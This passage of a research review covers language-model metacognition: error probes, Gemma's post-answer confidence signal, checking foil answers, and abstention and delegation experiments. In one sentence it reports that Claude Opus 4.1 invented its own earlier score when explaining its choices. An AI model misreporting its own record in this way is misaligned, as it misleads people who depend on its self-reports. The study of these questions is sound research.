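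Error probes also tend to fail when the type of task changes. A signal that meant "my answer is probably wrong" should work for both a trivia answer and a judgement about the tone of a film review. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions, and on other tasks did no better than scores based on the model's output. They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth, but each probe may instead have learned whatever cue went with errors on its own task, such as weak recall in trivia. Kazei found that about 81 per cent of the signal in Llama 3.2 3B remained when the dataset changed, but all of those datasets tested factual knowledge.

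### What do the activations add to the output?

Many of the cues that predict an error also affect what the model writes and the probability it assigns to each token. If an observer can get the same information from the output, a probe that predicts errors is weak evidence for a separate internal signal.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong predictor from information outside the activations. It combined the question, the answer and its format with token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B improved it on two tasks. In the open-ended task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a hacking technique or a type of software flaw, and an answer was wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice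 questions on cybersecurity. The results for Llama were:

| Task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The output had left very little to improve, so the gain of 0.004 doesn't show that activations are almost useless. For Qwen, a predictor that only had the numbers in the answer already reached 0.983, presumably because real catalogue numbers are easy to recognise. Ashuach and colleagues express gains as a share of the distance to a perfect score. On this measure, Llama's gains on the two tasks were much more alike, at about 14 per cent for catalogue numbers and 17 per cent for multiple choice. The gain also depends heavily on what the output predictor includes. When Li and colleagues left out Llama's explanations for the multiple-choice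 questions, the apparent gain from the activations rose from 0.039 to 0.060.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered "YES" in all 1,200 cases, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument that were not in the probe's training data. The model appears to represent whether a conclusion is valid without using that information in its answer.

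The explanation turned out to be mostly a badly placed threshold. The model chooses between the two answers by the difference between their logits:

m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. In this experiment m was always above zero, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. If m is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model says "YES" to both, while a threshold of 3 would separate them. Ranking the conclusions by m gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the values of m to centre on zero.

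The probe's remaining advantage over m was 0.076 in this very small model, but only 0.010 in a four-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in an eight-billion-parameter one. These were artificial logic problems, so the advantage may be larger on other tasks. But "models know more than they show" can sometimes mean only that a model's probabilities are more informative than its chosen answer. Even the remaining advantage is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe's task was to classify whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which is a first-order question.

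Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most studies test error probes. For the model with four billion parameters, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the activations reached 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so the errors were easy to see in the text. The probes looked more competitive when the researchers marked answers by matching keywords instead of judging their meaning. Those marks depended partly on an answer's wording, which the activations reflect.

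### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

Several experiments have found information inside a model that is missing from its answer. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model consistently gave a wrong answer even though the right one could be identified from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that, in a task with competing variables, a probe on the last layer could recover the correct value in 74 per cent of the cases where the model answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

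Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of eight models that had failed on factual questions. They called a failure readable if this token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. Depending on the model and which of three methods they used, 23 to 43 per cent of failures were readable. A probe trained on randomly assigned labels found only 10 to 15 per cent, so the result isn't just a product of the training procedure. But the three methods often picked out different failures, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent.

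The model may not have been close to giving the right answer in these cases, even though the answer was readable. To test this, Ruscio and Thompson raised the final support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. The model then chose that token in 83 to 92 per cent of all failures. Among failures that had started out about equally close to success, the readable ones recovered less often than the unreadable ones in all eight models, although the difference could have been chance in three of them. Ruscio and Thompson warn against interpreting readability as a belief. A token can be decodable in the middle of a model because it is associated with the subject, even if the model never comes close to choosing it.

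Behaviour also provides evidence that errors are not always due to missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately answered questions about the facts that decided between them. One setting of Claude had answered both factual questions correctly in 61 per cent of the cases where it chose the wrong candidate. In those cases, the model could state the relevant facts but didn't use them when choosing.

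These findings are compatible with the small gains measured by Li and colleagues and by Villuri and colleagues, because a right answer can be present in the middle layers and also reach the output as the second or third most likely token, where anyone who can see the probabilities would find it. The experiments also differ in what counts as hidden. Ruscio and Thompson compared the activations with the model's chosen token, while Li and colleagues compared them with everything they could extract from the output.

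But even a well-hidden right answer would be a first-order state. If a model's middle layers represent the answer as "Canberra" and its output is "Sydney", it contains two conflicting representations of Australia's capital. An error probe could use this conflict to predict the error, for instance because neither answer gets strong support. To represent its own answer as doubtful, the model would need a further state about that answer and how well its other information supports it. Such a state is most likely to form once there is an answer to assess, so the activations just after an answer are a better place to look for it than those at the end of the question.

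## Is the confidence signal formed after an answer about the model's own answer?

Models seem to judge their answers better after giving them. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that open and closed models stated before and after answering. In nearly every setting, the later ratings matched the models' actual accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though the gains were usually modest. They were largest in mathematics, where a written solution gives the model much more to check than a name or a date.

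Ratings that models give before answering seem to contain little that is specific to the model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about their abilities, such as whether they could answer a question without a supporting paragraph. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The difference in two models' confidence about a question barely predicted which would do better on it. A rating given after an answer might be more specific to the model, because it concerns something that model produced.

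### First-order and second-order confidence

The neuroscience paper *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several models of how people judge their own decisions. In a first-order model, the signal that made the choice also supplies the confidence. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a partly independent signal that can disagree with the choice. These terms describe how a system computes its confidence and leave open whether the result is a first-order state or a metarepresentation.

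Suppose a system has to choose between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. A signal X₁ is positive when its evidence favours Sydney and negative when it favours Canberra, and the system answers accordingly. Following Fleming and Daw, assume that over many such questions the signal averages +1 when the first option is right and −1 when the second is, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If both options are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

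P(Sydney) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X₁))

If X₁ is 0.3, the system answers "Sydney" with a first-order confidence of 0.65. The answer is wrong, but the system cannot detect the error from X₁, because it would have answered "Canberra" if X₁ had favoured Canberra. With two options, first-order confidence in the chosen one never falls below 0.5.

Now add a second signal, X₂, which is just as reliable but has its own independent noise. It comes out at −1, in favour of Canberra. A second-order system does not know how strong X₁ was. It knows only that it chose "Sydney" and that its choices are right 84 per cent of the time, which is how often a signal with this much noise falls on the correct side of zero. Combining the two gives

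odds on Sydney = exp(2X₂) × 0.841 / 0.159 ≈ 0.135 × 5.3 ≈ 0.72

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.42, so the system concludes that the answer it has just given is probably wrong.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, the postdecisional model, in which the system adds new evidence about the world to the original signal. In the example, the odds would be exp(2 × 0.3 − 2 × 1), or about 0.25.

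| Model of confidence | What the confidence depends on | Confidence in "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The signal that made the choice | 0.65 |
| Postdecisional | The same signal plus new evidence | 0.20 |
| Second-order | New evidence, the choice itself, and how reliable the system's choices are | 0.42 |

The postdecisional system also detects the error, although all its evidence is about Australia. So a system can detect its own errors without being second-order. The second-order system differs in that it uses its own choice as evidence, which requires information about how reliable its choices are. Fleming and Daw call this "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor".

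The postdecisional model predicts that people should distinguish their right and wrong choices better when they rate their confidence after choosing, and an experiment with anagrams found this. Language models show a similar improvement, but it is harder to interpret. A worked solution to a maths problem contains new evidence about the problem, so the postdecisional model could explain why a language model's ratings improve after it has written one.

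In a language model, the obvious first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. If the model always outputs its most likely token, these probabilities can never favour a different one, but they can still indicate that the answer is probably wrong. When many answers are possible, for example, the most likely one may have a probability of only 0.2. The lower limit of 0.5 applies only to choices between two options, so only experiments can show whether a model's confidence is first-order.

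### How Gemma arrives at a rating

Entropy neurons adjust how sharply a model predicts its next token, but the model has to express a rating such as "highly likely" in text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces where such ratings come from in Gemma 3 27B, which is larger and newer than the Gemma 2 models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, first collected the model's short answers to TriviaQA questions. In a new prompt, they showed it each question with "an answer you previously provided", followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

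The line break is the first token after the answer, and activity there cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that activity determines the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before anyone asked it to. Alternatively, the model may work out a rating only at the end of the prompt, by going back to the question and answer. The researchers used five kinds of intervention to decide between these explanations.

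They first steered the model with the difference between its average activation for the 25 answers it rated highest and its average for the 25 it rated lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so this direction does not just separate true answers from false ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering one token later had no effect. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. The added vectors were only 6 or 15 per cent as long as the residual stream, whereas those in the entity-feature experiments were about twice as long as the stream.

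For patching, the researchers replaced the answer's embeddings with averages over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was, and the ratings fell to the lowest level. When they restored the original activation at the line break, in layer 25 alone, 24 per cent of the lost confidence returned. Restoring the activation at the next token recovered none of it. In the opposite test, which they call noising, they left the answer intact and replaced the activation at the line break with an average over high-rated and low-rated answers. This disrupted the ratings only partly, so the model must have other routes to a rating.

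Activity at the line break could still carry the content of the answer instead of a level of confidence. To check, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. A highly rated answer's rating fell when it received the activation from a poorly rated answer, and the reverse swap raised the poorly rated answer's rating. These changes were larger than the disruption from swapping activations between two answers with similar ratings. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the transplanted activation must have carried something like a level of confidence that can attach to any answer.

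Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the line break back to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From the end of the prompt back to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the end of the prompt back to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | None |

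The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer at the line break, store it there, and retrieve it later to produce the rating. In the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the end of the prompt to the line break had no effect. But preventing all later tokens from attending to the line break changed 20 per cent of ratings, which suggests that the information can also travel through the instructions in between.

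This activity at the line break is the post-answer confidence signal. The researchers found much the same pattern in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping also worked, but noising the line break had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the reasoning, so the model could presumably get it from there.

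### Is this signal just the answer's probability?

The researchers summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the probability of the first token. Together, these explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break in layer 40 explained a further 38 per cent, although a probe on thousands of activations has an advantage over six numbers. The result shows that the activations contain more information about the rating than these probabilities do. It doesn't show that all of this information affects the rating, and layer 40 is well above the layers where interventions at the line break worked best.

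The token just before the answer provides better evidence because its activation directly determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. If confidence comes from the signal that chose the answer, this activation should strongly affect the rating. But steering, patching and noising at this token did not change the ratings. A probe on it explained about 20 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75 per cent for a similar probe at the line break. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a separate computation, as in a second-order model of confidence.

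### Detecting errors and correcting them

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the same signal helps Gemma 3 27B notice mistakes. The model answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, always giving its most likely answer. It then saw each answer again, said whether the answer was correct, and gave a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first answers to 79.2 per cent on the second. The model accepted 98 per cent of its right first answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

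The rise in accuracy cannot come from random variation between answers, because the model was not sampling. It could partly come from the format, because the first answers had to be short and contain no reasoning, while the second answers often included some.

The results for the wrong answers alone are more informative. The table shows how well three signals predicted which of these answers the model would flag as wrong. It also shows, for the 856 that the model went on to change, how well the signals predicted which new answers would be right. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

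| Signal | Which errors the model flags | Which corrections succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe at the line break, layer 30 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Token probabilities do not help predict which errors the model will flag. This is strong evidence against a purely first-order account. The theoretical argument is weaker because it leaves room for doubt about improbable answers.

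The figure of 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is what the researchers trained it to do, not how often the signal is right about the answer. The probe's reading correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model went on to prefer "yes" over "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The signal looks like an early version of the verdict, with many of the same mistakes. It can also influence the verdict. After the researchers removed the information about the answer, restoring the line-break activity in layer 30 brought back about 74 per cent of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing the line-break activity on its own had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

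About a third of the changed answers were right, and only the probe predicted which ones, with a modest AUROC of 0.61. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as information about whether the model knows enough to fix its error. But the activity at the line break may simply have begun to favour the right answer. If "Canberra" is gaining support while the model checks "Sydney", its second attempt is more likely to succeed, even if nothing in the model represents that it could do better. This would fit the earlier finding that right answers are sometimes readable in the middle layers of models that get the question wrong.

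The signal also seems to be more than a measure of how hard the question is. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. When they included this estimate, the probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer. They also report that the verdict direction was almost at right angles to the reliability direction, but two random directions in a space of more than 5,000 dimensions would be too.

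Kumaran and colleagues also tried a different task, in which the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They analysed only the trials they call neutral, because the model accepted nearly all its answers on the rest. A probe trained on this task predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence task. The two tasks seem to share part of the signal, and the trivia probe also relies on cues specific to trivia.

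### A second computation can be about the same world

Suppose you see the answer "Sydney" on a quiz sheet and think, "No, it's Canberra." You caught the error by reconsidering the question in a way that was at least partly independent of whatever produced the answer. But your thought is about Australia, and it would be the same thought whether you or someone else had written the answer.

Gemma's signal can come from a second-order computation without having second-order content. A computation is second-order if it evaluates an answer using information partly independent of what produced that answer. For the content to be second-order, the signal must represent another representation, such as the belief or guess behind the answer. In *Metacognition*, Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) also distinguish the order of a behaviour from the level of a representation. Proust (2019) objects to defining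 metacognition as second-order representation, because we need evidence to decide whether metacognition involves such representation.

Kumaran and colleagues compare the signal to recognition, as opposed to recall. A person who cannot recall the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong, because recognition works on an answer already given. The comparison explains well why checking an answer could draw on different information from producing it. But recognising that an answer is wrong does not require representing how anyone produced it.

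These experiments show that Gemma's confidence signal is partly independent of the token probabilities. That would also be true of a postdecisional system that had gathered more evidence about the world, so the experiments don't show that Gemma's computation is second-order in Fleming and Daw's full sense. For that, the fact that Gemma chose the answer would have to affect its confidence.

The signal is less likely to be automatically about the model's own answer because a transformer's activations depend only on the text so far. If someone else's answer appeared in exactly the same prompt and had the same words, the activation at the line break would be identical. The experiments rely on this, since the researchers pasted the model's earlier answers into new prompts. The signal can therefore reflect who gave the answer only through what the prompt says about it, or through how closely the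 answer matches what the model would have generated.

### Checking answers that the model did not give

Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma to check foils, which are wrong answers from another source. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, they had GPT-4o write a hard foil, an easy foil and an unrelated one. The prompt called every answer, including Gemma's own, "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer". The table shows invented examples for the question about Australia's capital.

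| Wrong answer | Example | How often the model accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Sydney | 59% |
| Hard foil | Melbourne | 31% |
| Easy foil | The Great Barrier Reef | 11% |
| Unrelated foil | Photosynthesis | 2% |

The model's stated confidence also fell as the foils became less plausible, from an average of 0.31 for hard foils to 0.06 for unrelated ones. Probes trained on Gemma's own answers also worked on answers it had not given. On the easy foils, they predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.84 and whether it would change the answer with an AUROC of 0.99.

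This is a kind of cue test, because the foils remove the model's own answer, which the signal would be about if it meant "my answer was a guess". Gemma had not guessed "photosynthesis", and the prompt did not suggest that it had. Yet much the same activity appeared and predicted the model's verdict in much the same way. The simplest description that covers both cases is "this answer fits the question" or "this answer is probably right", which is first-order content.

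Gemma did accept its own errors more often than the foils. The paper attributes this to a bias towards self-generated answers in one place, and to how hard each answer is to evaluate in another. The second explanation needs no representation of the self. It is also quite plausible, because Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while the foils covered all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma had probably answered correctly. It is easy to reject "Melbourne" if you know that the answer is "Canberra". A fairer comparison would use only the questions Gemma got wrong, and compare its own answers with equally plausible wrong answers from elsewhere.

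The same difference may explain why the signal predicted successful corrections much better for foils, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. Whether the model can replace a foil with the right answer depends largely on whether it already knew that answer.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a similar preference in six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the comparable errors from other models would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

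Jin and colleagues then had the models solve the questions again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79 per cent of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan once will often misread it in the same way again, and so accept its earlier answer. This makes its own errors harder for it to detect, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

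### Could the signal still be about the answerer?

A defender of metarepresentation can accept the foil results. People may judge their own answers much as they judge other people's, and Fleming and Daw built their second-order model on that idea. Someone who infers that another person was guessing represents that person's state of mind. If they apply the same inference to themselves, the result is a metarepresentation, even though the method also works on other people. In a later review, Fleming describes confidence in one's own decisions as an inference that draws on a model of the world and a model of one's own cognitive system. On this view, Gemma has a general ability to evaluate answers, which counts as self-evaluation when the answer is its own.

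Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that activity just after an answer predicts whether the model will later stand by the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The signal might therefore mean something like "I would stand by this", but it could also be an ordinary opinion about the world, since those also predict what someone will say better than they predict the truth. A person who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will stand by that answer, even though the belief is about Australia and not about their own answer.

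The reply therefore depends on whether the signal includes information about the answerer. It doesn't need to when the answer is one like "photosynthesis", which is wrong whoever gave it. But in Fleming and Daw's model, confidence changes with the reliability of the person who chose. In the example with Sydney and Canberra, the chance that Sydney was correct would have been 0.12 based on the second signal alone, but it rose to 0.42 because a fairly reliable system had chosen Sydney. If the system had been right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance would have been about 0.17.

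Researchers could test for this effect by showing Gemma the same question and answer under different labels, such as "your answer", "an expert's answer" and "a beginner's answer". The label comes before the answer, so it could affect the activity at the line break. If the activity changed with the label, the signal would include some information about the answerer. Existing results only hint at the outcome. Gemma accepted 68 per cent of its wrong answers under the label "Your answer" and 59 per cent under "The candidate's answer", but the second figure comes from a smaller set of questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also cites evidence that choosing an answer can inflate a language model's confidence in it, as it does in people. The model may be treating its own choice as evidence, or the presence of an answer in the prompt may be enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

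The researchers describe the signal as self-evaluation and relate it to introspective awareness, but they write that whether the process is introspection "in a stronger sense remains an open question".

A clearer test would separate being right from having guessed. Suppose Gemma guesses "Canberra". The prompt then adds an encyclopedia entry that confirms the guess, and repeats the question and answer. A signal that means "this answer is correct" should now be high, but a signal that means "my answer was a guess" should still mark it as a guess, because the entry does not change how the model reached its answer.

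## Do models use these signals as information about themselves?

On many accounts of representation, what a state represents depends partly on how later processes use it. A fuel gauge's needle varies with the fuel level and may also vary slightly with the battery's voltage. It represents fuel rather than voltage because drivers use it to decide when to refuel. Gemma's activity just after an answer also correlates with several things, and how the model later uses that activity may help show which of them it represents.

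What a driver does about the gauge also depends on the driver's plans. With a quarter of a tank, the same person might fill up before a long journey or drive straight to a nearby shop. A float valve has only one response to each water level. The difference comes to this:

fixed link: action = f(signal)

flexible use: action = f(signal, goal, circumstances)

For a language model, the goal might be to do well under a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when

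p > λ / (1 + λ)

Answering requires p > 0.5 when λ is 1 and p > 0.8 when λ is 4, so if p is 0.7, the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. A fixed link from low confidence to "I don't know" would give the same response in both cases. The refusals that researchers produced by steering entity features could have come from such a link, because the researchers changed the feature but not the model's goal.

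To pass the use test, a model must use the signal flexibly and as information about itself. The second requirement is harder to establish.

### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions under different conditions. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, except in the steering experiment, which needed access to a model's activations.

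| Phase | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | GPT-4o got 63.7% right |
| 2 | The same, with a fifth option for abstaining | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% |
| 3 | The same as phase 2, on 500 of the questions, with steering | Gemma 3 27B abstained on between 7.0% and 66.5% |
| 4 | Abstain if confidence is below a stated threshold | GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds |

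The researchers measured confidence in phase 1 as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match how often the model is right. The model could not abstain in that phase, so the measure could not simply reflect a decision to abstain. In phase 2, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77 per cent. Ten more points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

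Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. The researchers measured difficulty by GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 attempts at each question, with the options in different orders. They also measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and represented the question's meaning and wording as a set of numbers. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any of these measures.

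For the steering experiment, they selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the phase 2 format, half with a large margin and half with a small one:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

The steering vector was the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Its length was at most 6 per cent of the residual stream's, yet steering in one direction raised the abstention rate from a baseline of 28.2 per cent to 66.5 per cent, and steering in the other lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

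This is a large effect, but the vector may not represent confidence alone. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group, while abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. The groups also differed, then, in how close the model was to abstaining, so the vector could have pushed Gemma directly towards that option. The researchers attribute 67 per cent of the effect to probability shifting between the answers and the abstention option. But Gemma always gave its most likely option, so this shift is nearly the same event as choosing to abstain, rather than a separate cause of it.

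Abstention can also follow uncertainty without any signal of uncertainty, because the fifth option competes with the answers. Suppose the fifth option always has a probability of 0.3. If the model strongly favours one answer, that answer might get 0.6 and win. If the model favours none of them, each of the four gets 0.175 and the fifth option wins. The model then abstains exactly when it is uncertain, although its support for abstaining is constant. The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and an instruction to choose the fifth option if no answer was clearly correct, so abstaining could express a judgement about the options.

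Phase 4 is a better test of flexible use because it changes the right action without changing the question. The prompt told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be correct, and to abstain if the figure was below T per cent, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The researchers fitted this equation, in which C is the confidence from phase 1, D is difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability:

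P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_T·T + β_C·C + β_D·D)

In GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's confidence had effects of about the same size. If a model followed the instruction exactly, a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold. In practice it offset a rise of 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. GPT-4o was far too cautious. At 80 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was only 46 per cent. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100.

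The models' response to a given level of confidence therefore depends on the instruction, so a fixed link between confidence and response cannot explain it alone. The models may still not be comparing confidence with a threshold. The equation adds two influences, so it would fit just as well if higher numbers in the prompt made the fifth option more likely and strong support for an answer made it less likely.

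### Putting confidence to an unfamiliar use

The Delegate Game also has the problem of competing options, but a control experiment addresses it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the game from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. The game first shows the model 50 questions, its own answers, and whether a fictional teammate got each one right. The model must then either answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate, to maximise the team's score. Training data contains many examples of people expressing doubt but few of people handing quiz questions to a teammate with a known record, so models are less able to imitate what a person would say.

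Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer format. A model might delegate a question just because it looks hard, so the analysis controlled for the subject, the type of answer, difficulty ratings from people where available, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. Some models also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation, which for a single control variable z is

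r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a model's certainty and its choice to answer correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation, controlling for how easy the question looks, is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation.

For many models, choosing to answer a question had a significant partial correlation with having answered it correctly in an earlier test. But the highest correlation was only 0.3, and few models had significant correlations on all four sets of questions. Correctness is a poor measure of confidence, because models can be confidently wrong. The results were stronger when Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's earlier answer. Most models with available entropy data had significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets, and the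 highest was close to 0.5.

In the control experiment, the model first output only a decision to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. No answer was competing with the delegate option when the model chose. The models Ackerman selected for this version still generally delegated more when they had been uncertain, though the effect was smaller, so competition between tokens cannot explain the whole result.

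The models were much less successful at the game itself. A team does better than either member alone only if the model delegates the right questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better, by 5.4 points on the scientific multiple-choice questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. Signs of difficulty in the question often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30 per cent of the cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it sometimes invented its own earlier score, giving 22 per cent in one reply and 64 per cent in another. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the experiment dates from August 2025, so current models may do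 better.

Delegation is also easy to influence from outside. *Nudgeability* (2026) measured how language expressing confidence or doubt affected whether reasoning models answered or delegated. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the median difference in delegation between confident and doubtful language was 20.6 percentage points. But whether a model changed its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided. If the models were guided mainly by their own chances of success, doubtful language should have had the most effect on problems they were likely to get wrong.

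### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can use information about what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt saying that the earlier response was lost, and calculated

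lift = (changes in the game − changes after the neutral prompt) / (100% − changes after the neutral prompt)

A model that changed 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60 per cent in the game would score 0.5, about as high as any model scored. Some of the changes could come from choosing at random, picking an implausible option, or becoming more erratic. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both multiple-choice sets for only three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These models tended to switch to their original second choice. Models that did well at this game often did not do well at delegating, which suggests the two games require different abilities.

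When a model is told that its answer was wrong, but not which option that was, switching to its second choice may reflect self-knowledge. But the model could also treat the message as a sign that the most obvious option is a trap, and give less weight to whichever option looks best, which would only require a belief about the question. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that somebody else's answer was wrong. If it avoided its own first choice just as often, it would not need information about its own earlier answer to make the switch.

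### Transfer from one use to another

A model could learn to delegate well by using a rule that works only for that task, such as handing over any question that contains an obscure name. If training on delegation also improved the model's confidence ratings, such a rule would be a poor explanation, because it wouldn't help the model choose a rating.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) found this kind of transfer in Llama 3.1 8B. The Delegate Game training examples were labeled only "answer" or "delegate". After training, the model's stated confidence in a separate task corresponded more closely to its uncertainty when answering directly. The base model already showed a weak correspondence, so the training probably strengthened its use of information already present. Changing activations along related directions altered the model's stated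 confidence but had little effect on the accuracy of its answers.

Another ICML paper, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, looked for a shared signal without first training the model to delegate. It identified directions in the residual stream that vary with uncertainty between answers to factual questions. The same directions carried over to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Ablating them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model seems to have other sources of the same information.

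In separate experiments, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this changed whether the model answered a user or replied "I don't know". The direction came from confidence ratings, so the result avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment, whose direction was partly defined by the abstention option.

Training a model to express confidence in one way does not always improve how it expresses confidence in another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence as a number, with targets based on how consistently each model answered a question. This worked well for the trained task. On school mathematics, the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76. But the models did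 not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve their numerical confidence. Training on both tasks produced broader gains. The two tasks may draw on different signals, or on one signal that the model has to learn to express in two ways. Comparing two questions also requires the model to keep two levels of confidence apart, which practice with single questions does not teach.

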